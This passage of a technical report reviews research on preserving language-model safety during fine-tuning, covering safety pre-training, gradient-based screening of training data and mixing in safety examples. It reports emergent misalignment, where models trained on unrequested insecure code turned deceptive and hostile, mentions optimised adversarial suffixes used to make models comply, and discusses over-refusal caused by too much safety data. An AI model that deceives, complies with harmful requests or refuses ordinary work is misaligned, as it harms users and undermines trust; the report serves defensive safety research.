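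These methods target harmful fine-tuning data and may not help when the data is harmless. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested several defences on harmless datasets. The starting model's harmful-response rate (the paper's "attack success rate") was 4.5%.

| Method | After medical data | After financial data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 | 81 |
| Vaccine | 99 | 94 |
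| RepNoise, another developer-side method | 10 | 88.5 |

According to the paper, Vaccine shifts embeddings along the gradient of the task loss, and without harmful examples this pushes the model towards harmful behaviour. But the original method uses the loss on safety data, and is applied before the model is trained on any customer's data. In the workshop experiment, Vaccine therefore appears to have been applied during fine-tuning. If so, the 99% result is a strong reason not to use it at that stage, but weak evidence about models whose developers used it earlier. Customisers still have little reason to prefer a model trained with Vaccine, since its reported successes are against harmful data.

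### Safety data in pre-training

Some of the largest improvements come from changing the pre-training data, though so far mainly in small models. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web dataset. They then gave each model the same instruction and safety training, after which all of them refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K's school maths problems:

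| Pre-training data | Harmful answers after maths (%) |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6 |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0 |

Maini and colleagues rewrote moderately unsafe pages to keep the information but explain the dangers. For the most harmful pages, they used a model to write conversations in which an assistant refuses a related request, then turned those conversations into educational articles.

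Removing all unsafe text made the model slightly worse than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found that training only on safe text produced the least safe models before instruction tuning. With ordinary sampling, models were safest after maths fine-tuning if they introduced the safety material about 20% of the way through pre-training.

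Maini and colleagues reduced the rate further, to about 8%, by inserting a special marker into unsafe text during pre-training. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure discards the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to keep using that procedure afterwards. Introducing the marker only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%.

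Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, repeated the maths test on SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. SafeLM's rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, while the rate for SmolLM2, a conventionally pretrained model of the same size, rose from 2.6% to 14.2%. Both studies favour safety pre-training, but their rates differ so much that neither is a good guide to the rate another customiser would see.

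SafeLM scored 26.6% on MMLU, barely above guessing, compared with 49.6% for SmolLM2. Shang and colleagues attribute the lower score to safety pre-training. Maini and colleagues, however, found no such drop when they compared models with the same amount of pre-training, and SmolLM2 had far more than SafeLM. Whatever the cause, SafeLM is too weak for most commercial uses.

Shang and colleagues therefore tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to more capable models. The larger model writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards SafeLM's. After maths fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B models trained this way had a harmful-response rate of 11.6%, compared with 18.7% for those given ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%, but almost all of that improvement came from one of the four test sets, so the result needs repeating.

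*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies a different kind of pre-training data, text about how AI systems behave. It found that the benefits of this data survived further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. But models generally kept their earlier level of misalignment regardless of their pre-training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the better data made their alignment more durable.

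Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on school maths, which usually weakens safety less than fine-tuning on general instructions. It is unclear how well the benefits of safety pre-training would survive fine-tuning on a dataset like Alpaca.

### Size and precision

Choosing a larger model does not reliably help. When Hsiung and colleagues used all the safety data, Llama-2-13B gave harmful answers 53.3% of the time after fine-tuning on SamSum, compared with 29.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model did better with Gemma-2, where the 9-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the 2-billion-parameter version.

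Numerical precision may matter more. Quantised models store each weight with fewer bits so that they fit on smaller machines. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* found that quantised models lose safety much more readily during fine-tuning than full-precision models. Anyone who plans to fine-tune a quantised model should therefore test the safety of that version, even if the full-precision version has already passed.

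### A small trial

A company can compare two or three candidates before committing to one:

1. Choose models that are good enough at the task, and measure each one's harmful-response rate and over-refusal.
2. Fine-tune each on the same sample of the company's data, using the planned method and settings. The full planned run is best, because damage can appear late.
3. Repeat each run with three random seeds, because fine-tuning makes safety results less consistent, as Fraser and colleagues found.
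4. Test every resulting model on the same requests, and check its task score, over-refusal and coherence.

The company should set a minimum task score in advance and then compare the final harmful-response rates of the models that reach it. Suppose three candidates reach the minimum and produce these rates on 440 requests:

| Candidate | Before (%) | After, by seed (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
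| A | 1 | 12, 17, 22 | 17 |
| B | 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 6, 10, 14 | 10 |

Candidate A looked safest before fine-tuning but is the worst choice afterward. B has the lowest average and varies least, though its results overlap with C's. The company could run more seeds or choose between B and C based on cost and task performance.

The trial's result applies only to the training method it used, because LoRA and full fine-tuning can affect the same model's safety very differently. A company that changes its method should run the trial again.

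## Screening the fine-tuning data

Some harmless examples damage safety far more than others. In *What's in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson selected 100 harmless examples by their likely effect on a model's safety. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) report in *Follow the Gradient* that fine-tuning on those 100 raised the harmful-response rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. If a small part of a dataset causes most of the damage, a customiser may be able to find that part and leave it out.

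### Why filters for toxic content miss it

A content filter checks only the text of an example. It would pass the phone repair shop's answer "Form B7", although thousands of such answers might change how the model begins its replies, including its refusals.

Reddy and colleagues measured how much such a filter helps, using Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 post-training examples. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, scored every example from 0 to 5 with a rubric that ranged from hate speech down to financial advice without a disclaimer. They removed the worst-scoring fifth and trained four models on the rest. They then sent the models harmful requests, each followed by a string of tokens chosen to make the model comply.

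In the three smallest models, screening the data changed the attack success rate by between -2 and +1 percentage points compared with training on all the data. In Llama-3.1-8B, screening lowered the rate from 11.7% to 8.7%, but removing a random fifth of the data also lowered it, to 9.7%.

Toxicity scores can identify openly harmful datasets. *Accidental Vulnerability* used six datasets and found a correlation of about 0.7 between a dataset's toxicity and the success of later attacks. But two of the six consisted of harmful answers, and these raised the average success rate by 24 and 43 points. The other four, Alpaca and three sets of legal, engineering and cybersecurity questions, raised it by 1 to 3 points, so the correlation gives little help in choosing between harmless examples.

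### Safe and dangerous directions

Training on an example moves the weights in a particular direction, which the example's gradient gives. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* introduces a method called SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation), which scores each example by that direction:

1. Train one copy of the model on 3,000 harmful answers and another on about 10,000 pairs of answers that favour the safer one. Subtracting the starting weights from each copy gives a "danger direction" and a "safety direction".
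2. For each fine-tuning example, calculate how a single training step on it would change the weights.
3. In each weight matrix, scale this change to length 1. Measure how far it points along the danger direction, and subtract how far it points along the safety direction.
4. Add up the results for all the matrices.

For an example *z*, with ΔW for the change in matrix *m* after scaling and V for the two directions, the score is

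$$\text{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m \Big(\langle \Delta W_m(z),V_{\text{danger},m}\rangle-\langle \Delta W_m(z),V_{\text{safety},m}\rangle\Big)$$

If a change points 0.3 along the danger direction and 0.1 along the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.2 to the score. Without the scaling in step 3, very short answers get the highest scores whether or not they are harmful. They consist mostly of first and last tokens, which are hard to predict and therefore produce large gradients.

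To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca, took five groups of 1,000 from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after training on Dolly, with a danger direction built from BeaverTails.

| Model | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
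| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

These differences are very large for groups of equal size drawn from one ordinary dataset. The rate fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. When the groups were ranked by a gradient score based on He and colleagues' method, this happened in one of six.

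The ranking depends on where the researchers measure the training step. They chose sensitive points, where safety changes quickly, such as a late checkpoint from an earlier fine-tuning run. Measuring at a less sensitive one cut the gap between the riskiest and safest groups from 69 to 37 points. When scores from the most sensitive checkpoint did not predict the damage consistently, they sometimes used the third or fourth most sensitive one instead. The 10 out of 12 result therefore partly reflects choices they made after seeing how the scores performed. A customiser could copy those choices only by fine-tuning on each group first, which defeats much of the purpose of a score.

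The method that came closest to SQSD was, surprisingly, a reward model that rated how safe each example's content was. It produced an average gap of 44 points between its riskiest and safest groups, while SQSD averaged 55 points with the BeaverTails direction and 44 with one built from another dataset, Aegis. The reward model was much worse at ordering the groups in between, but it might do nearly as well for someone who only wants to discard the worst examples. The judge model in Reddy and colleagues' experiment did much worse, perhaps because Tulu 3 is cleaner than Dolly and Alpaca.

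SQSD uses public safety data, whereas the similarity check in the previous section requires the developer's own. It needs two reference training runs, a pilot run and gradient calculations for every example. The paper gives no running time. Scores from one model can rank data for another, which would let a customiser score with a small model and train a large one. Scores from Qwen3-8B worked well for Qwen3-32B, where the rates ran from 28.9% for the riskiest group down to 2.0%. They worked less well for Llama-3.1-8B, where even the safest group produced a rate of 28.0%.

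The researchers also did not test screening itself. They compared models trained on different groups, but did not remove the riskiest examples from a full dataset and train on the rest. They did not report how well the models did at any task, so any loss of skill is unknown.

### Tracing unsafe answers back to the data

Reddy and colleagues ran the full test. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, scores an example by how closely its gradient matches the gradients of known unsafe answers from a public set of 43,469. It involves no reference training runs.

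A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, which makes it impractical to store one for each of 939,343 examples. Reddy and colleagues calculated the gradients with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and used only its last four layers. They compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to two lists of 32 numbers, *u* and *v*. The similarity between a training example *x* and an unsafe answer *t* is then

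$$s(x,t)=\sum_{\ell}(u_\ell^{x}\cdot u_\ell^{t})\,(v_\ell^{x}\cdot v_\ell^{t})$$

where the sum runs over the matrices. They sorted the unsafe answers into clusters, gave each training example its average similarity to the closest cluster, and removed the highest-scoring fifth. Calculating the gradients for all of Tulu 3 took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three seeds.

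| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Judge model | He and colleagues' score | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SimpleLoRIF gave the lowest rate for every model and did best against an attack that leads the model towards a harmful request over several turns. Across tests of general knowledge, instruction-following, maths, coding and medicine, no average score fell by more than about 1 point.

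But many attacks still succeeded against the filtered models, and the largest improvement was 11 points. That is small next to the gaps in the SQSD experiment, though the two are hard to compare because one study used optimised attacks and the other used plain harmful questions. Tulu 3 is also closer to a developer's post-training data than to a company's task data, since it includes, for example, refusals of harmful requests.

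SimpleLoRIF removed some of those refusals. It removed about 40% of each of two safety-related subsets, perhaps because a refusal shares its subject with unsafe answers to the same request. Losing these refusals may explain why removing more data eventually stopped helping. For Llama-3.2-1B, the attack rate fell from 38.0% to 33.7% when Reddy and colleagues removed 10% of the data and to 30.3% when they removed 20%, but rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%. A customiser whose data includes refusals should probably exempt them from the filter.

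### Ordinary data that teaches something wrong

Some data looks harmless until someone checks whether it is correct. HealthCareMagic-100k, which contains about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website, would be an obvious choice for training a medical assistant. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 28% of the answers counted as relatively safe when GPT-5.6 Sol scored them.

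In one exchange, a patient with pain and a swollen neck 36 hours after root canal treatment asks whether to fly and go diving the next day. The answer says there is no need to postpone the trip and gives doses for an antibiotic and painkillers. It does not ask about allergies or suggest an examination. The rubric was strict, since it also penalised prescribing, which doctors may do and a chatbot should not. That is a real problem with such data, however, because a model trained on it learns to answer as if it were the doctor. (Real conversations may also contain private details, which need a separate check.)

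Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in one field can affect its behaviour in others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025; *Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user had not requested. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material. The effect therefore depended both on the flaws and on the assistant supplying them to someone who had not asked for them.

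A software company could collect similar data by accident if it trained a model on old code without checking it. Gradient scores would probably not have revealed the problem. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure examples from Betley and colleagues and compared their gradients with those of the misaligned models' harmful answers. They calculated how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 87% in a Mistral model that had already become misaligned, but 43% in the same model before the insecure training. For Qwen, it was 60% after the training and 55% before.

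The method may therefore help find the cause of misalignment afterwards, but it is of little use for screening this kind of data beforehand. Checking whether the examples are correct is more promising. Programmers can run tests and security scanners on code, while medical or legal answers need review by an expert, or at least by a model with a detailed rubric. A toxicity filter would accept the dentist's polite answer and might also accept the subtly wrong medical advice that Kaplan used.

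### Learning from trusted medical answers

Expert review of 100,000 answers is expensive, so Shi and colleagues reviewed some and used them to select others. Their method gives every unreviewed candidate a weight and chooses the weights at two levels. At the lower level, a model trains on the weighted candidates. At the upper level, the weights change so that the resulting model predicts a set of trusted answers as well as possible. With σ for the weights, ω for the numbers that determine them, and ℓ for the loss on one example, the problem is

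$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\left(\theta^{*}(\omega);z^{\text{safe}}_i\right)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_j)$$

Solving this exactly would require a full training run for every set of weights, so the practical version alternates between two small steps. It first updates the model on a mixture of trusted and candidate answers, with at least 94% of the emphasis on the trusted ones, then lowers the weights of candidates that the model predicts badly. In effect, candidates that resemble the trusted answers keep their weight. An extra term stops a few candidates from taking most of the weight, as happened with SEAL, an earlier two-level method.

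GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 25,000 answers to make them safer, and five licensed clinicians checked each one in three rounds. The computing took only 7 to 8 GPU-hours, including the final training. The candidates for fine-tuning were another 25,000 examples, and every method except full training kept 20,000 of them. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 466 patient questions and a score for general medical skill. Higher is better for both.

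| Candidates used | Llama-3.1-8B, safe | Llama-3.1-8B, skill | Qwen3-8B, safe | Qwen3-8B, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 | 57.3 | 15.1 | 79.8 | 30.8 |
| Random 20,000 | 62.9 | 14.6 | 81.8 | 31.2 |
| SEAL's 20,000 | 64.7 | 18.9 | 82.6 | 31.3 |
| Shi and colleagues' 20,000 | 69.3 | 19.0 | 85.6 | 31.8 |

Selection did not reduce medical skill and may have improved it. Its effect on safety is less certain than the 12-point gain over full training suggests. Removing a random fifth of the data also raised Llama's safety by 5.6 points, though it does not make the data safer on average, so part of the 12-point gain must come from chance or from training for fewer steps. Compared with random selection, the gains are 6.4 and 3.9 points, based on a single random seed.

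The candidate answers also made selection easier than it would be in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten 20,000 of them with the same instructions it used for the trusted answers, and the other 5,000 were dangerous answers left in their original form. A selector could therefore have done well by recognising the rewritten style. Selecting from a hospital's 25,000 unedited answers of mixed quality would be harder, and the hospital might do better to rewrite the bad answers than to discard them.

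### When the task needs the risky examples

Screening can remove examples that teach the task. Reddy and colleagues found that SimpleLoRIF removed maths examples with Python error messages at 1.7 times the usual rate for their subset. In a typical example, the model's code fails, and the model identifies the error and continues. SimpleLoRIF also removed simple requests to write a Python function at 1.7 times the usual rate. A company training a coding agent would want many such examples. Reddy and colleagues stress that these are patterns in what the filter removed, and that nobody has shown error messages weaken safety.

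Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) build this conflict into the selection itself in *SAFE-DRIFT*. The customiser supplies a small set of good task examples and a set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The method finds the weight change that would improve the task most while keeping the predicted change on the protected prompts within a budget, ρ:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ -g^{\top}\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta\le\rho\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

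Here *g* is the gradient of the task loss, ε limits the size of the change, and F is a Fisher information matrix like the one in the theory of curved training paths, calculated on the protected prompts. When both limits apply, the best change is proportional to −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where α depends on the budget. Suppose the protected behaviour has a sensitivity of 25 to one direction and 1 to another, and α is 1. The method divides the task gradient by 26 in the first direction and by 2 in the second, so the first direction's weight relative to the second falls to a thirteenth of what it was in the task gradient. The method then selects the examples whose combined gradient comes closest to this change.

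Screening reduces the gain on a task more when the task and the protected behaviour rely more on the same directions. When Jung and colleagues trained a model to code while protecting its existing level of stereotyping, its coding score rose by 13.2 points, compared with 13.6 for random selection. They also trained a model on medicine while protecting truthfulness and resistance to social bias. There, 77% of the candidate examples helped the task partly through sensitive directions. SAFE-DRIFT cut the loss in truthfulness from 6.9 points with random selection to 3.8, but the medical score rose by only 1.5 points instead of 3.3. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the medical score rose by 3.4 points with SAFE-DRIFT and 3.6 with a rival method, so it is uncertain how much SAFE-DRIFT reduces the medical gain.

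Most of the computation goes into one gradient per candidate, about the same as for other gradient-based selectors. The protected set needs only prompts, because the model generates the answers. Jung and colleagues used between about 250 and 4,200 prompts. A customiser could in principle use harmful requests as the protected prompts, but they did not test refusals. A similar Fisher score in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* did not clearly track harm in models trained with LoRA, which is some reason for caution. The budget limits a predicted change and does not guarantee how the finished model will behave, so Jung and colleagues recommend choosing the budget by testing.

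With any of these methods, a customiser can check whether filtering hurts task performance by training some models with 5%, 10% and 20% of the data removed by score, and others with the same amounts removed at random. If the task score falls further with the filter than with random removal, the filter is probably removing examples that the task needs. The customiser can then restore those examples and add safety examples to the mixture, or keep the questions and have the starting model rewrite the answers. Rewriting the answers greatly reduced the damage in Fraser and colleagues' experiment.

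## Mixing safety examples into the training data

The most common remedy is to add safety examples to the task data, so that the model keeps training on refusals while it learns the task. A typical safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal or a safe reply. The mixing ratio, *r*, is the share of fine-tuning examples that are safety examples. Customisers have to choose the examples and the ratio, and a poor choice can be worse than adding no safety examples. In several experiments, adding a well-known public safety dataset more than doubled the harmful-response rate.

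### The first trials

In the best-known early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained base versions of LLaMA and Falcon, which had no safety training to lose, on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they took harmful questions from a public collection, reworded them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, most of them refusals. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained without the safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions.

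The model's answers became less harmful with 100 safety examples, and substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000. Those 500 to 1,000 examples made up about 2% to 5% of the mixture, though the paper's summary gives the figure as 3%. Scores on general tests hardly changed. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions, such as where to shoot a photo.

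The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house").

Qi and colleagues (2023) tried the same safety data on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already had safeguards. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone had raised the model's harmful-response rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples mixed in, the rate was 21.8%, 19.7% or 22.1%, respectively. The differences between those three rates are within sampling error for 330 test requests, so there is no sign that quadrupling the safety data helped.

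None of the mixtures brought the rate close to 5.5%. Qi and colleagues expected this, because OpenAI had used RLHF to make the model safe, while the mixtures added only supervised safety examples. The small number of these examples may also have mattered, since 1,000 is only about 2% of a mixture with all of Alpaca. Unfamiliar style in the refusals is a less likely reason, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had written them.

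### Safety examples that the model writes itself

The developer's own safety data would be a natural choice, but developers rarely publish it. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model generate a substitute. They borrow the idea from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new skills without losing old ones. One of its methods is replay, which trains the network again on examples of an earlier skill. Their procedure has four steps:

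1. Prompt the safety-trained model to write requests about chosen safety topics, then have it answer them.
2. Discard near-duplicates, requests that are off the topic, and requests with unusually high or low perplexity.
3. Use a guard model to find the unsafe answers, and rewrite those answers so that they are safe.
4. Mix the results into the task data. Where there are enough rewritten answers, make them half of the safety examples.

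Training then minimises the average loss on the task examples plus a weighted average loss on the safety examples:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[-\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safety}}\left[-\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\right],\qquad \lambda=\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Here θ' is the weights being trained, *x* is a request and *y* is its target answer. With 10,000 examples in total and r = 0.1, the mixture has 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 task examples. The weight λ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the average safety loss counts one ninth as much as the average task loss. Keeping all 10,000 task examples at the same ratio requires 1,111 safety examples.

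Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five tasks: two sets of maths problems, sentence completion, pronoun puzzles and medical exam questions. They ran each experiment three times. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning at r = 0.1, averaged over the five tasks and four safety test sets. Aegis is another publicly available safety dataset.

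| Safety examples | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| Developer's own | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| Generated by the model | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

Mixing in the generated examples cut Llama 3's rate from 6.28% to 0.58%, while mixing in BeaverTails raised it to 31.60%. Fang and colleagues attribute the increase to low-quality or noisy examples. BeaverTails labellers could mark an answer as safe even if it wasn't a refusal, so the dataset's "safe" answers may include many that engage with dangerous questions.

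OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose developer published its training data. The generated examples protected it about as well as the original ones, with rates of 0.50% and 0.60%. But the rate was only 0.95% even without safety examples, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well generated data would replace the original in a model that loses more safety during fine-tuning.

Most of the loss of safety happened early in training. When Llama 3 trained on school maths alone, its harmful-response rate on one test set, WildJailbreak, rose from 10.50% at the start to 21.48% at step 3,000 and 22.88% at step 7,000. When the training data also included the generated examples, the rate was below 1% by step 3,000 and stayed there.

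That is far below the starting rate, so the method must do more than preserve what the model had already learned. A comparison of different versions of the generated data shows where the improvement comes from. These are Llama 3's average rates:

| Generated examples | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28 |
| Unfiltered | 5.91 |
| Requests filtered, answers unchanged | 5.99 |
| Requests filtered, unsafe answers removed | 4.99 |
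| Requests filtered, unsafe answers rewritten | 0.58 |

Training Llama 3 on its own unedited answers helped very little. Nearly all of the benefit came from correcting its unsafe answers, so the method is closer to extra safety training than to replay. For OLMo 2, which was much safer to begin with, the rate was between 0.50% and 0.57% with every version of the generated data.

Rewriting potentially hazardous answers as refusals could teach the model to over-refuse, which the main experiments did not measure. In one generated request, a novelist asks for a vivid description of a murder scene, and Llama 3 agrees to help. Fang and colleagues cite this as a potentially hazardous answer, but many companies would want their model to help with crime fiction.

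Task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most cases. Mistral's accuracy fell more, from 82.4% to 73.1% on the pronoun puzzles and from 56.9% to 52.7% on the medical questions.

### More safety data can make things worse

Fang and colleagues chose *r* = 0.1 after testing values from 0 to 0.3 on OLMo 2 and Llama 3. As *r* rose from 0.1 towards 0.3, Llama 3's rate on WildJailbreak rebounded from 0.86% to 8.07% after fine-tuning on school maths, and from 0.62% to 4.54% after fine-tuning on harder maths. The researchers suggest that the larger volume of generated data adds noise that makes the model worse at distinguishing what to refuse.

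Another possible reason is a shortage of rewritten answers. Unsafe answers usually make up less than 10% of the generated data, so a larger sample may have to include more answers that were already safe. Safe answers of this kind did little for Llama 3. Repeating the test with a constant proportion of rewritten answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

The paper's theory does not help with choosing *r*, because it gives only an upper bound on the loss of safety. One term in the bound is proportional to 1/λ, and others grow as the generated data departs from the original. The first term shrinks from 9 units at r = 0.1 to 2.3 at r = 0.3, yet Llama 3 became less safe over that range. This does not contradict the theory, since the loss can rise while staying below the bound.

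The bound is also useful only if the generated data closely resembles the original. Fang and colleagues checked this for OLMo 2 with MAUVE, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The generated requests scored 0.46, compared with an average of 0.29 for three public datasets, and the generated answers scored 0.65, compared with 0.24. The generated data matches the original better than the public datasets do, but the requests in particular still look quite different from the developer's.

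### Choosing examples that fill a gap

A customiser who doesn't want to generate data can select useful examples from a public dataset. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three models harmful requests from Aegis and separated the requests each model already refused from those it answered unsafely. They then used one group or the other in fine-tuning, pairing every request with the same one-sentence refusal. The requests a model had answered unsafely gave better protection for all three models, which agrees with the results of rewriting Llama 3's answers.

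DataRx replaces the two groups with a continuous score. It first runs 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers through the model and records the internal activations at the last token. At each layer, it averages the activations of the refusals to get a centre, C_r, and those of the harmful answers to get another, C_c. For any request and answer *d* with activations *h*, the refusal score at that layer is

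$$s(d)=\cos\left(h(d),C_r\right)-\cos\left(h(d),C_c\right)$$

For each request, the method averages this score over all layers, once for the dataset's safe answer and once for the model's own answer, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the dataset's answer averages 0.30 and the model's own answer averages −0.20, the example gets 0.50. If the model already refuses and its answer averages 0.28, the example gets only 0.02. The customiser keeps the refusals with the largest differences.

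Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or only about 70 to 100 per run. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, which they call the attack success rate, averaged over the seven tasks and three test sets.

| Safety examples | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
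| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Adding random BeaverTails examples again made the models less safe, this time when they made up only 1% of the training data. Adding selected BeaverTails examples instead gave a modest benefit, but for Llama 3 and Mistral, random examples from Aegis worked better still. The choice of dataset can therefore matter more than the choice of examples within it. Task scores generally changed by no more than about 2 points.

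Part of the improvement from selection probably comes from keeping only refusals, since the random samples were not limited to them. A simpler method that also keeps only refusals and balances them across categories of harm nearly matched DataRx on Aegis, with rates of 6.0%, 5.7% and 32.9%. It did much worse on BeaverTails, with rates of 27.9%, 22.7% and 71.7%. The gap score seems to help most when the safety data is poor.

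Protection also varied by task. The selected Aegis examples cut Llama 3's rate from 31.0% to 0.9% after training on school maths, but only from 28.5% to 15.0% after training on code. For Qwen2.5 trained on code, random Aegis examples did better than selected ones (3.2% against 12.9%). The averages may therefore be a poor guide for a company building a coding assistant.

### Matching the style of the task

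*Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) proposes rewriting the safety examples to look like the task data. If the task data is multiple-choice questions, for example, the harmful requests are written as multiple-choice questions too. In tests on Llama-2 7B, this gave a much lower harmful-response rate than other ways of choosing safety data with the same proportion of safety data, and it preserved task performance.

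Zhang and colleagues tested the same method at their ratio of one to 100. With Aegis, rewriting lowered the average rates from 7.5% to 6.1% for Llama 3, from 13.8% to 9.6% for Qwen2.5, and from 37.8% to 30.1% for Mistral. The improvement was larger with BeaverTails, but Llama 3 was still no safer than without any safety examples.

Each model also reworded the dataset's safe answers in its own style. With Aegis, the reworded answers worked worse than the originals, at 12.2% for Llama 3 and 20.7% for Qwen2.5. Familiar wording alone does not seem to make a safety example useful.

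When safety examples are mixed into the task data, the model learns both together, and rewriting the safety examples in the task's style can teach it to still refuse harmful requests in that format. Hsiung and colleagues found that safety training lasts longer when its data is unlike the task data, but in their experiments the model finished safety training before it saw the task, so later training could overwrite whatever the two datasets had in common.

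### Harms that general safety data does not cover

Most public safety datasets consist of plainly dangerous requests, so they may not protect against subtler kinds of bad advice. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on about 1,000 examples that recommend keeping or sharing data when this is appropriate, such as research data that others need to reproduce a result. The models then gave similar advice about private data, such as mobile app users' records. The share of bad answers on privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%.

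Bakman and colleagues added 500 to 4,000 general safety examples to the training data. Even the largest amount, four times the size of the task data, did not reliably reduce the problem, but 50 examples of good advice about privacy brought the rate back to its starting level. The privacy examples came from the same generated collection as the test questions, so a customiser's own examples might work less well.

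Bakman and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary data. They picked 391 Dolly examples in which the answer is a choice between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more unfair answers about groups of people, such as which job applicants to avoid, than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

It is hard to know where a harmless habit will become harmful. Scores on Bakman and colleagues' general tests barely changed after the privacy training, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. The phone repair shop could start with habits a model would clearly learn from its data. If many of its examples recommend backing up everything on a phone, it could add a few involving a customer's private photos, where the right answer is to leave them alone.

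### Over-refusal

The 2,000 safety examples that made Bianchi and colleagues' model overcautious were 9% of the mixture, close to the 10% (r = 0.1) that Fang and colleagues recommend. The same ratio may not have the same effect, because Bianchi and colleagues' models had no previous safety training and the two sets of examples are very different. The similarity is still a good reason to measure over-refusal before adopting r = 0.1.

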